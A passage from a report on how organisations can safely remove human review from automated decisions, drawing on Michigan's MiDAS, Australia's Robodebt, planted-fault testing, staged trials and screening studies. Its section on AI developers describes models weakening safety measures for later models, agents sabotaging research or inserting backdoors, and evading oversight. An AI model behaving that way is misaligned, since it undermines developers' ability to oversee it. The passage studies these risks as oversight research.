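Even with these reservations, 44% is a very poor result for decisions that an investigator had handled. An analyst who set out to show that removing people causes accidents could cite the 85% and leave out the 44%. Accident researchers have long worried about this problem, which they sometimes call "what you look for is what you find". An accident investigator who expects to find eroded safeguards will find some in almost any organisation. One remedy is to write down a rival explanation before starting and look for evidence that would distinguish it from the expected one. In Michigan the rival explanation is that the rules themselves were bad, and the 44% supports it. Bringing back an examiner but keeping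 the same logic trees would probably have left many wrong findings in place.

The errors came to light slowly, although there were early signs. Metro Times reports that fraud cases spiked immediately after the launch and reached nearly 27,000 by the following year. Managers could have taken this for success, since the system was meant to find fraud. The backlog of appeals then grew, peaking at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit cited by FOX 17 (2016).

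In August 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 cases from the queue for its own staff to review. FOX 17 (2015) reported the next month that staff had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8%. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions on 28 August (Justia, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, 2020).

Outsiders then had to push for a full count. The state's auditor general found that the computer had been wrong in more than 90% of appealed cases. WDET's *Levin* (2016) describes Congressman Sander Levin's complaint that Michigan was ignoring a federal instruction to re-examine every case. The state committed to a review when it settled a separate lawsuit. The agency finished the review in August 2017, almost four years after the launch and two years after it switched off the automatic decisions. By then it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and a new state law required a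 person to verify any finding of fraud.

Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total, but their outcomes were a good guide to the rest. The auditor's figure of more than 90% is close to the 85% that the agency later found among the computer's unappealed findings. Twenty decided appeals would have been enough to reveal a serious problem. If judges had reversed 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate would have been about 68% to 99%. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the agency couldn't have assumed the same rate for everyone. But it could have checked a few hundred randomly chosen unappealed findings within weeks.

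An insurer whose AI system makes few mistakes would get a much weaker signal from appeals. In the running example, only 0.5% of decisions are harmful escapes after the reviewers leave. Even if all 500 escapes a month were wrongly refused claims, and appeals settled 7% of them, only about 35 would be discovered, mixed in with appeals against correct refusals. With the reviewers in place, about 14 would be discovered.

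### Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015 to 2019

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared recipients' declared earnings with the annual totals that employers reported to the tax office. A difference was only a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and where overpayment was most likely. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

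A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, later described how the government replaced this work. According to its overview, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), recipients under the new scheme had to disprove the difference themselves, usually online and sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. If they didn't respond, or only confirmed the annual total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt.

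Suppose a waiter earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The waiter's annual earnings are 13 × $1,500, or $19,500, which averages $750 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The waiter therefore appears to have hidden $750 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and is told to repay money that the government had rightly paid. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings were steady. Officers had used it before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that the result was accurate.

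Like MiDAS, Robodebt was not a modern AI model. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who says Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". In his reading, the inquiry's basic message is that a human should have been in the loop.

Officials received warnings before the scheme started and throughout its operation. The table draws on the commission's overview and on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

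| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | In the department's own analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount. | They continued developing the scheme. |
| 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. | They sent the cabinet a proposal that didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed. |
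| May–June 2015 | In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% didn't respond, far more than the budget had assumed. | They drafted a brief for the head of the department but didn't send it. |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that the process didn't gather the information needed to work out debts properly. | They didn't deal with her concerns, even after she wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. |
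| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt. | They didn't appeal, and went on averaging. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible. | They never had the advice finalised. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. | The government stopped raising debts on that basis in November. |

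The 95% figure should be read with care, because it counts a debt that is wrong by only $5 as different. But it came from comparing automated decisions with human ones on the same cases, the same kind of test that an insurer would run before removing its reviewers. The department went ahead despite the very bad result.

Removing the officers let the department work on a much larger scale. In September 2016 it moved from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which equalled the number of files officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. By then newspapers had reported many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them.

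The discovery lag was therefore short, or arguably negative, since some officials knew of the fault before it took effect. The long delay was between recognizing the fault and acting on it. Officials raised debts by averaging from July 2015 to November 2019, and for almost three of those years the problem was public knowledge. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. Several people the department had pursued for debts died by suicide. The scheme was meant to save A$4.8 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

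Outside oversight also failed, and its failure made the scheme harder to stop. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into Robodebt in early 2017. Officials at the Department of Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's report raised technical problems but didn't question whether averaging was legal. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

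In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, restored some human involvement by requiring a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts in the following three financial years. Sun's summary of the inquiry is therefore incomplete. The human check was valuable before 2015 because a compliance officer could obtain real pay records, and an officer who approves an averaged figure without them adds very little.

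Hindsight is a serious objection to any list of warnings like this one. The commission received more than 958,000 documents, and anyone who searches that many knowing the outcome will find some that look prophetic. It also studied only one scheme, so its report can't show how many harmless policies drew similar objections from lawyers. Still, most of these warnings seem important even without hindsight, because they concerned the scheme's central feature and several came from the officials and lawyers whose job was to assess it. The commission also found that officials hid the legal advice, which suggests that they understood its importance at the time.

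### Signs to watch for, and how far to trust them

Both systems treated a person's failure to reply as evidence against them. An insurer can therefore count the claims it refuses because the claimant didn't answer a letter, and compare that number with what it expected. It can phone a random sample of those claimants to find out whether the letter arrived. It should also investigate any sudden change in the number of refusals, even one that managers had hoped for, and calculate the share of appeals that succeed, grouped by the month of the original decision.

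Other signs concern how an organisation handles bad news. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that when a department receives draft legal advice, it should, within three months, either have the advice finalised or record why it has not. The insurer could apply the same rule to audits, test results and complaints from its own examiners. A register of these items would show how many have been open for more than three months and who is responsible for each. The commission also recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions. The insurer's equivalent of such a decision would be any lost appeal whose reasoning applies to other claims.

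A sign that appears before accidents may be just as common where no accident follows. Suppose that 5% of automated pipelines fail badly in a given year, and that 80% of those have a growing backlog of appeals beforehand. If only 10% of sound pipelines have such a backlog, the chance that a pipeline with one will fail is

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 30%

This is six times the usual risk and a good reason to act. If 70% of sound pipelines also have a backlog, the chance is less than 6%, so the sign is almost useless. An analyst who studies only failures can establish the 80% but not whether the other figure is 10% or 70%.

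The missing figure has to come from places where nothing went wrong. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at a plant in West Virginia. An investigator deciding how much weight to give the state of the safeguards at Bhopal could have counted how many were out of service at the West Virginia plant on an ordinary night. For MiDAS, an investigator could compare Michigan with other states that automated parts of their unemployment systems and kept their error rates low.

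Near misses are more common than accidents and often easier to study. The fault behind the Microsoft 365 outage would have remained a near miss if traffic had been lighter that day. While the insurer's reviewers are still at work, it has 200 near misses a month, which are faulty decisions that reviewers passed and later checks stopped. It can take a sample of these and an equal sample of sound decisions, and ask the same questions about both. If reviewers spent less than a minute on 60% of the near misses but only 15% of the sound decisions, haste deserves attention, whereas it explains very little if the second figure is 55%.

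Near misses are also a biased sample, because they include only the faults that a later check stopped. The insurer should add the escaped faults that appeals and audits reveal, however late.

Well-documented cases are scarce, and there is no good remedy for that. The Michigan and Australian cases are unusually well recorded because courts and public inquiries forced officials to release documents, and companies rarely face that much scrutiny. Both were also government programmes meant to recover money from people who could seldom afford a lawyer. Two cases can show that a particular kind of failure happens and suggest what to watch for, but they can't show how often removing human review leads to harm, so the insurer shouldn't use them to estimate its own risk.

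### Drift inside AI developers

Researchers have begun to ask whether safeguards could weaken in the same way at companies that build AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They describe "precursor pathways", in which a model now in use weakens the company's safety measures and a later model exploits the weakness. The earlier model might weaken them deliberately, but they could also weaken because staff gradually come to rely on AI too much.

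The second possibility closely resembles Rasmussen's argument, since nothing visible happens when the first safeguard weakens. It remains a hypothesis, because the reviewers brainstormed their pathways, had little contact with the company, and report no evidence that such drift has happened at Google DeepMind.

The reviewers did find that an outsider would struggle to check the published argument, because it covers use of the model inside the company but doesn't specify which teams would use it or what oversight would apply to them. Without that information, outsiders can't list the safeguards, which is the first step of an accident analysis. The reviewers also want developers to state how long such an argument remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

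Severe harm doesn't require a deceptive AI. In 2012, ordinary controls at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to stop a single faulty software change, which sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Kasneci and Kasneci argue more broadly that, in any organisation that uses AI, everyday routines can make a failure seem normal before anyone recognises it as a hazard. Their perspective article doesn't estimate how common this is. They want people who approve important AI recommendations to explain each decision in their own words, which would help to measure the problem. If a company kept those explanations, an analyst could later see when they became shorter or began to repeat one another, and so estimate when real scrutiny started to decline.

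Outsiders currently have very little data on whether human safety review is weakening. The figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected on review at OpenAI and Anthropic describe a single point in time, so reading 50 flagged transcripts a week could be a decline from 500 or an increase from five. For outsiders to detect drift, the companies would need to publish the same figures regularly, along with the number of transcripts flagged and the time people spent on each one they read.

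## What planted faults and accident analysis can each reveal

Planted-fault trials start from errors that someone chose, while accident analyses start from harm that has already happened, so each method can reveal things that the other can't.

| Question | Planted faults | Accident analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give a catch rate? | Yes, for the types of fault planted | Rarely, because records seldom show how many similar faults the checks stopped |
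| Does it find faults that nobody foresaw? | Seldom, because someone has to think of a fault before planting it | Yes, once they have caused harm that someone noticed |
| Does it show how safeguards interact? | Partly, if the faults go through the whole pipeline | Yes, but only for the combination that occurred |
| Does it detect organisational pressure? | It can show that a check is getting worse, but not why | Yes, if investigators can read internal documents and question staff |
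| Does it work before harm occurs? | Yes | Only if investigators study near misses |
| Does it cover long delays? | Only if the organisation replays old data or plants the trigger as well | Yes, but the answer comes after the harm |

### How much people foresee

A trial covers only the faults on somebody's list, and research in hospitals suggests that such lists are far from complete. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, used different methods to list what could go wrong. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, but fewer than half of the risks on each list were also on the other. Using capture-recapture, the researchers estimated a total of 190 risks, about 80 more than the two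 groups had found together.

Even 190 is probably too low, because both groups worked from the same diagram, which showed only the steps under the service's own control. Investigations of past incidents and interviews with staff indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors. Both lists largely omitted those risks.

A British radiotherapy centre did better. It had anticipated 25 of 38 incidents in its advance analysis, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*.

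The worst result comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which examined 15 incidents in a personal assistant that Wu built from AI agents. The system's automated audit could not have fully prevented any of them, and in 12 cases the cause was something nobody had thought to check. The audit's failure is less surprising given that Wu studied only incidents that occurred while every automated indicator looked normal. The count of 12 is more informative, but it comes from a single system, and Wu classified the incidents with help from an AI model.

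### Would planted faults have exposed MiDAS?

Nobody ran a planted-fault trial on MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for finding unemployment fraud, so we can only infer what one would have shown. If the agency had invented 20 claimants who had made honest mistakes, and had left the fraud questionnaire unanswered for ten of them, a trial before the launch would have found MiDAS flagging all ten for fraud, because its rules treated a missing response as proof of intent. A small sample would have been enough, because fixed rules give the same result every time.

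Whether those ten findings would have been scored as errors depends on where the correct answers came from. If the agency had taken them from its own rules, MiDAS would have passed. A later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes the agency's director as saying that "it did what we thought it was to do." MiDAS would have failed if the answers had been written by Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, who testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and wanted such findings to rest on substantial evidence.

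Planted faults could therefore have exposed the system's wrong findings before launch if someone independent of its designers, such as an appeals judge, had decided what counted as correct.

A simple trial with invented claimants would still have missed some of what went wrong. One claimant in the case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said the agency had sent her questionnaires to an address where she no longer lived, and several of its later letters came back as undeliverable. The trial would have missed this problem unless someone had thought to give an invented claimant an old address. In another case, more than a year passed between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have recorded no finding.

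### Would they have exposed the legal error in Robodebt?

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged people's annual earnings to calculate welfare debts, often produced the wrong amount, and the law didn't allow the government to establish a debt that way. The department could easily have exposed the wrong amounts by testing the system on an invented casual worker who owed nothing and seeing it calculate a debt. But that result might not have changed its decision, because it went ahead even after its own comparison in 2014 showed that averaged debts were usually wrong.

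A trial would probably not have exposed the legal error, because the people running it would have counted an averaged debt as correct. An outside investigation made the same mistake after the harm had begun. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (April 2017) said that better planning and system testing could have reduced many of the scheme's problems. But as iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* reports, the office had examined the system's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time. The office was checking the debts against rules that contained the error, and officials had misled it about the legal advice.

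Some people did see the problem. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, a document that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February 2015 mentioned a possible need to change the law, but the proposal that later went to cabinet left this out. A trial might therefore have exposed the legal error if a lawyer had decided the planted cases from the legislation without seeing the department's rules. An insurer can do the same by asking an outside lawyer to decide some of its planted claims from the policy and the law alone.

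### Could past accidents supply a catch rate for an AI reviewer?

An organisation can show an AI reviewer the faulty work behind past accidents and count how often it objects. The organisation can't tell from that count alone whether an objection would have prevented an accident, because someone would have had to act on it.

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a test by Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Datadog reconstructed code changes that had contributed to incidents and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It then asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than ten cases, or about 22%. In Anthropic's similar test of its own reviewer, the figure was about a third.

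The Datadog figure implies a sample of about 50 incidents, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%, allowing for chance alone. The engineers also knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have seemed at the time. OpenAI, which sells Codex, doesn't report how often the tool raised similar warnings about harmless changes.

Every fault in the sample had already passed human review, which is the larger problem and one that Anthropic's test shares. In the running example, the existing checks stop 800 faults a month and 200 escape. If a new AI reviewer catches 22% of the escapes, that is 44 faults. The test doesn't show how many of the other 800 the reviewer would catch. It could be none or all of them, so the reviewer's overall catch rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%. To narrow this range, the insurer has to test the reviewer on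 faults that people caught, or on planted ones.

A replay's result also depends on the model and what it can read. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made the company's programming tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. The bug had passed several human and automated reviews as well as the usual tests. When Anthropic later replayed the faulty change with the other code needed to understand it, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. A reviewer in daily use wouldn't necessarily have had that other code, and Anthropic has since begun to make more of it available.

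Accident analysis can also be slow to reveal a broken check. In Wu's system, 67 checks did nothing but report success for months, because the program that ran them looked for their instructions in the wrong place. Wu discovered this after planting a violation that should have set off a new check but didn't. An accident analyst would have had no reason to examine those checks until something they were supposed to stop had caused harm.

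### Paired measures for AI companies

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research and how this affects human oversight. One is a test in which a company instructs an AI agent to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or inserting a backdoor, and reports the percentage of these actions that its oversight detects.

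Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this experiment as low to moderate. The company needs an isolated copy of its research environment, a model trained or instructed to misbehave, and records of the attempts and the detections. The experiment can't show whether an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to. The isolated environment may also be unrealistic and change how the model behaves.

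Another measure is retrospective. The company randomly samples AI-generated work, such as code changes and data analyses, and records how much human review each item received, what defects people later found, how serious they were and when they were found. It then reports the share of items with defects and the time taken to find them.

Chan and colleagues rate this as low to moderate too, and say it needs the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and the defect may surface long after publication. Much work combines human and AI contributions, so the company has to track who or what produced each part. Later checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI errors.

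Comparing defect rates by level of review can also mislead because companies tend to review risky work more closely. Reviewed code could therefore have more defects than unreviewed code even if the reviewers are excellent. The comparison is much more reliable if the company randomly chooses which items to review.

The experimental measure could also improve a third measure, the count of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Chan and colleagues warn that this count may be far too low, because a system may try to evade detection. Suppose a company's oversight detects 60% of planted attempts and has recorded 12 real ones. If real and planted attempts are equally easy to detect, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real attempts, or more if real ones are harder to detect.

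### Turning accident findings into planted faults

People tend to plant the faults that are easiest to create. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025) examined public software projects on GitHub and found that network faults and server shutdowns made up about 75% of planted faults, while faults inside the application made up less than 3%. Software and configuration faults are also important causes of real failures, so a team could run many such tests and still miss much of what goes wrong. Accident findings can help teams correct the mix of faults they plant.

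The first step in analyzing an accident is to separate the trigger from whatever spread the failure and whatever hid it, as Wu does. In one incident, a malformed character caused an error, a badly designed program mixed the error messages with ordinary data, and an AI model turned them into a confident report about a crisis that hadn't happened. The report looked routine, and no check flagged it.

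Planting the same malformed character would test only one trigger. Planting several kinds of error message in the data would test whether the checks can stop a false report, whatever causes it. Wu found that every recurrence in the system's records followed a repair that addressed only the trigger.

The insurer could learn from MiDAS in the same way. The failure would start with a letter sent to an old address. When the deadline passed without a reply, the pipeline would automatically refuse the claim and send the refusal to the same address, so the claimant wouldn't know to appeal. The insurer can test for this by inventing claimants with outdated addresses and running their claims past the deadline in a copy of the pipeline.

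Testers should also plant variations on past accidents, such as a claimant who is in hospital or a reply that staff attach to the wrong file. Exact copies aren't enough, because catalogues of past defects can miss faults that depend on context. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) explains that how well a planted software fault represents real ones depends on its location, its context and the conditions that activate it, as well as its type.

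Before repairing anything, the insurer should run the planted fault through the pipeline as it was at the time of the accident. If the checks stop it easily, the explanation of the accident is probably incomplete. For example, the reviewers may have had twice their normal workload that week, in which case the trial needs to reproduce that too.

After the repair, the insurer should test with variations that the repair team hasn't seen. Wu planted 16 problems, ten of them copies of past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system detected all of them only after Wu added further checks. The repairs worked on those problems, but the final 16 out of 16 would be a poor estimate of the catch rate for new ones.

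*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a related procedure, piloted in one hospital department, in which each incident report started two reviews. Safety officers investigated what had happened, and another specialist checked whether the department's list of possible failures already included it. The aim was to improve the list, but an insurer could also use such a list to choose which faults to plant. For software, *IBIR* (2020) presents a research method that uses bug reports to choose where to plant faults and which kinds.

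### When the two methods disagree

Suppose the insurer plants several types of fault while its reviewers are still at work, and its checks stop 95% of them. With 1,000 faulty decisions a month, it would expect 50 harmful escapes. Its staff then examine 50 past escapes that appeals and audits revealed. Forty were refusals after a claimant failed to answer a letter, a type of fault the insurer had never planted, and the other ten were of types it had.

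The insurer therefore plants 200 faults of the missing type, and its checks stop only 40 (20%). The file in such a case looks complete because it shows that the letter went out and the deadline passed.

The insurer can now estimate how common each type is by dividing the number of known escapes by the share that the checks miss. Forty escapes at a miss rate of 80% imply 40 / 0.80 = 50 faults of the missing type. Ten escapes at a miss rate of 5% imply 10 / 0.05 = 200 faults of the other types. The missing type therefore makes up 50 of every 250 faults, or 20%. Applied to a whole month, this gives:

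| Per month | Types in the first trial | Missing type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that the checks stop | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Harmful escapes | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The original 95% catch rate was correct for the faults in the trial, but the insurer had four times as many escapes as it expected. The missing type is only 20% of all faults, but it made up 80% of past escapes because the checks rarely stop it. Someone working from the accident findings might give that type a weight of 80% instead of 20% and calculate an overall catch rate of 35%, which is too low.

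The estimate assumes that the checks haven't changed and that people are equally likely to discover both kinds of escape. But a claimant who never receives the refusal letter is less likely to appeal. If people were half as likely to discover escapes of the missing type, there would be 80 of them for every 10 escapes of the other type. The missing type would then make up a third of all faults, and the overall catch rate would be 70%.

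Sometimes the insurer's checks stop 95% of planted faults of the type that caused most of the harm. The planted faults may have been too easy to catch, or the checks may have been weaker when the accidents happened. The real faults may also have reached customers by a route that skipped the checks. Or this type of fault may be so common that the 5% that the checks miss does most of the damage. The insurer can investigate these possibilities by planting close copies of the real faults and tracing which checks the originals passed through.

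### Faults that both methods miss

Both methods depend on someone recognising that a result is wrong. Suppose the insurer misunderstands a clause in its own policy and builds the mistake into its AI system. The reviewers and the examiners who write the planted claims learned the same interpretation, so the planted-fault trial would score the wrong decisions as correct. Claimants might not appeal, because the refusal letter quotes a real clause, and then there would be no accident to analyse either.

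A fault can also be too unusual for anyone to imagine and too rare to have happened yet. Planting more claims or searching longer through old accidents won't do much to reveal such a fault.

Both methods may also rely on the same faulty records. In Wu's longest incident, backups failed for 60 days because the computer's operating system blocked access to a disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. A trial scored from such records could be as wrong as an accident investigation that used them.

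Wu estimates that people discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system had sent to its user. The insurer could ask people who don't know its internal rules to read randomly chosen claims, along with the policy and the decision letter, and say what seems wrong. The readers should include an outside lawyer and someone who advises claimants. If the misunderstood clause affects 2% of claims, it causes 2,000 wrong decisions a month, twice as many as the insurer knows about. A random sample of 150 claims would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision, though a reader would have to question the insurer's interpretation to notice it.

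## Removing review in stages while keeping a comparison group

The insurer can use planted faults and accident analysis only to forecast what will happen without reviewers. To check the forecast, it has to let some real decisions take effect without review. It can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by starting with a few of its lowest-risk claims, and it can measure the damage by continuing to review randomly chosen similar claims for comparison.

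### Choosing the first claims

In the running example, removing review from all claims would raise harmful escapes from 200 to 500 a month, which few insurers would accept. But the extra 300 may not be spread evenly across claims. Suppose half of the 100,000 monthly claims are small payments for things like glasses and dental check-ups, and the later checks catch almost every fault that reviewers catch in those claims. Nearly all of the extra escapes would then come from the other half, and the insurer could consider removing review from the small payments only.

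Small payments are also a good place to start because mistakes in them cost little and can mostly be reversed. If the system pays too little, the insurer can send the difference. But wrongly refusing an operation may do permanent harm before anyone reopens the claim. The insurer can only reverse a mistake that somebody notices, so it still has to audit small payments, especially for overpayments.

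The law rules out removing human review in some cases. Michigan, for example, now requires a person to verify any finding of unemployment fraud. The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (White & Case, a law firm, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment screening and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028 (CADE Project, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*).

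Annex III includes systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't mention private insurance claims, so the insurer would need legal advice on whether its system counts as high-risk. The Act requires that people be able to understand, monitor and stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't generally require them to approve every decision. Until the duties apply, nobody can be sure how much sampled review regulators will accept. The postponement also doesn't change the EU's data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

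### Agreeing on the largest acceptable worsening

Before any claim skips review, the insurer should fix a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening it will accept. An ordinary statistical test is designed to detect a difference, and if the trial is too small, it will usually miss one that exists. If the insurer compared 1,000 reviewed claims with 1,000 unreviewed ones, and the true escape rates were 0.2% and 0.5%, it would expect two harmful escapes among the reviewed claims and five among the unreviewed ones. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so the insurer would report no significant difference even though removing review had more than doubled the rate of harmful escapes.

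A non-inferiority test assumes that removal is too harmful unless the data rule this out. The insurer calculates a confidence interval for the increase in harmful escapes, and removal passes only if the top of the interval is below the margin.

Suppose 0.2% of small payments are harmful escapes with review, and the insurer sets a margin of 0.1 percentage points. At 50,000 small payments a month, the insurer is accepting up to 50 extra harmful escapes a month. It runs a trial with 24,700 claims in each group and finds 49 harmful escapes with review and 52 without. The increase is about 0.01 points, and its upper confidence limit is 0.08 points, which is below the margin, so removal passes. With 65 escapes in the group without review, the upper limit would have been about 0.14 points and removal would have failed, even though an ordinary test would still have found no significant difference.

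The insurer has to choose the margin before seeing any results, or managers will be tempted to pick one the results already meet. It also needs a separate, much smaller margin for serious harm, so that a fall in trivial errors can't hide a rise in dangerous ones.

### How many claims the trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of claims in each is about

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / D²

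Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected escape rates, and D is the difference the trial has to resolve. a depends on how often the insurer will tolerate a false result, and b depends on how likely it wants the trial to succeed. Telling an escape rate of 0.5% from one of 0.2% with a two-sided 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success takes about 6,100 claims per group (a = 1.96, b = 0.842, D = 0.003). For a one-sided non-inferiority test, a is 1.645 and D is the margin minus any true increase.

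| Aim of the trial | Claims per group |
|---|---|
| Tell 0.5% from 0.2% | 6,100 |
| Rule out a rise of 0.1 points from 0.2%, if there is no true rise | 24,700 |
| Rule out a rise of 0.1 points, if the true rise is 0.05 points | 111,000 |
| Rule out a rise of 0.04 points (a fifth), if there is no true rise | 154,000 |

These numbers hold only if the insurer finds every harmful escape in both groups, so it needs to allow for errors nobody has discovered yet. A trial can fail even when removal is acceptable. In the third row, the reviewers contribute a little, but less than the margin, and the insurer needs more than four times as many claims to show that removal is acceptable.

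### Assigning claims and widening in steps

A computer should randomly assign each claim to review or no review after the AI system has made its decision, so that nobody preparing the file knows which group it will join. Assigning all of a policyholder's claims to the same group is better than assigning each claim separately, because an error in one claim, such as a wrong date of diagnosis, can cause a wrong refusal in the next.

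The insurer should analyse each claim in the group the computer assigned it to, regardless of how it was handled afterwards. Suppose a manager pulls the riskiest-looking 2% of claims out of the unreviewed group and sends them to reviewers. If the insurer then counts those claims as reviewed, the unreviewed group will look safer than it was and the reviewed group will look riskier.

An organization removing review in stages also has to look equally hard for errors in the reviewed and unreviewed groups, for instance by having examiners check finished decisions without knowing which ones were reviewed. It should also keep each reviewer's workload the same. If half the claims no longer go to review and the same staff read the rest, they may read more carefully than before, and the comparison group will no longer represent the old way of working.

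With 50,000 small payments a month, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | Claims decided without the usual review | Comparison group | Extra harmful errors if the true rate without review is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, with an examiner checking each before it takes effect | None | 0 |
| 2 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 18 |
| 3 | 24,700 | 24,700 | 74 |
| 4 | 47,500 a month | 2,500 a month | 143 a month |

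The second stage is too small to prove that removal is safe, but it would probably reveal a rise to 0.5%, with about 18 harmful errors. If the insurer went straight to the fourth stage, the same rise would cause 143 a month until somebody noticed. Between stages, the insurer has to wait for delayed errors to surface. It should also set the date of each analysis in advance, because a manager who checks the figures every week and stops the trial as soon as they look good is more likely to mistake chance for a real result.

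### A delayed outcome in Swedish breast screening

A Swedish trial of mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer, is an example of this kind of test where errors take up to two years to appear. In standard practice, two radiologists read every image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of using an AI system to decide which images needed a second reader and to help radiologists find suspicious areas.

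In the trial, the AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. About 90% went to a single radiologist, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading work. Because a radiologist still read every examination, the trial provides evidence about removing the second reader but not about removing human review entirely.

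Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to the two methods. The number of cancers found at screening was available early. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. But finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many were missed, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Some of these are tumours that readers overlooked and that were diagnosed only later, while others grew after a correct reading. The interval cancer results came out in January 2026, three years after the last woman joined.

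There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20, and the new method passed narrowly. Even with more than 50,000 women in each group, equal numbers of interval cancers would have put the upper limit at about 1.34, and the trial would have failed.

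The AI method also found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the other method, and raised no more false alarms. The trial can't separate the effect of losing the second reader from the effect of the AI's help, because both changed together. That doesn't matter to a hospital choosing between the two methods, but a hospital that already uses AI can't tell directly from these figures what would happen if it dropped the second reader.

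### Meta's automatic code approvals

Meta has removed human review on a far larger scale, but without a randomised comparison. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves code changes and merges them into the company's shared code. Meta built it because the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720.

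RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Changes written by an AI tool then have to pass three filters:

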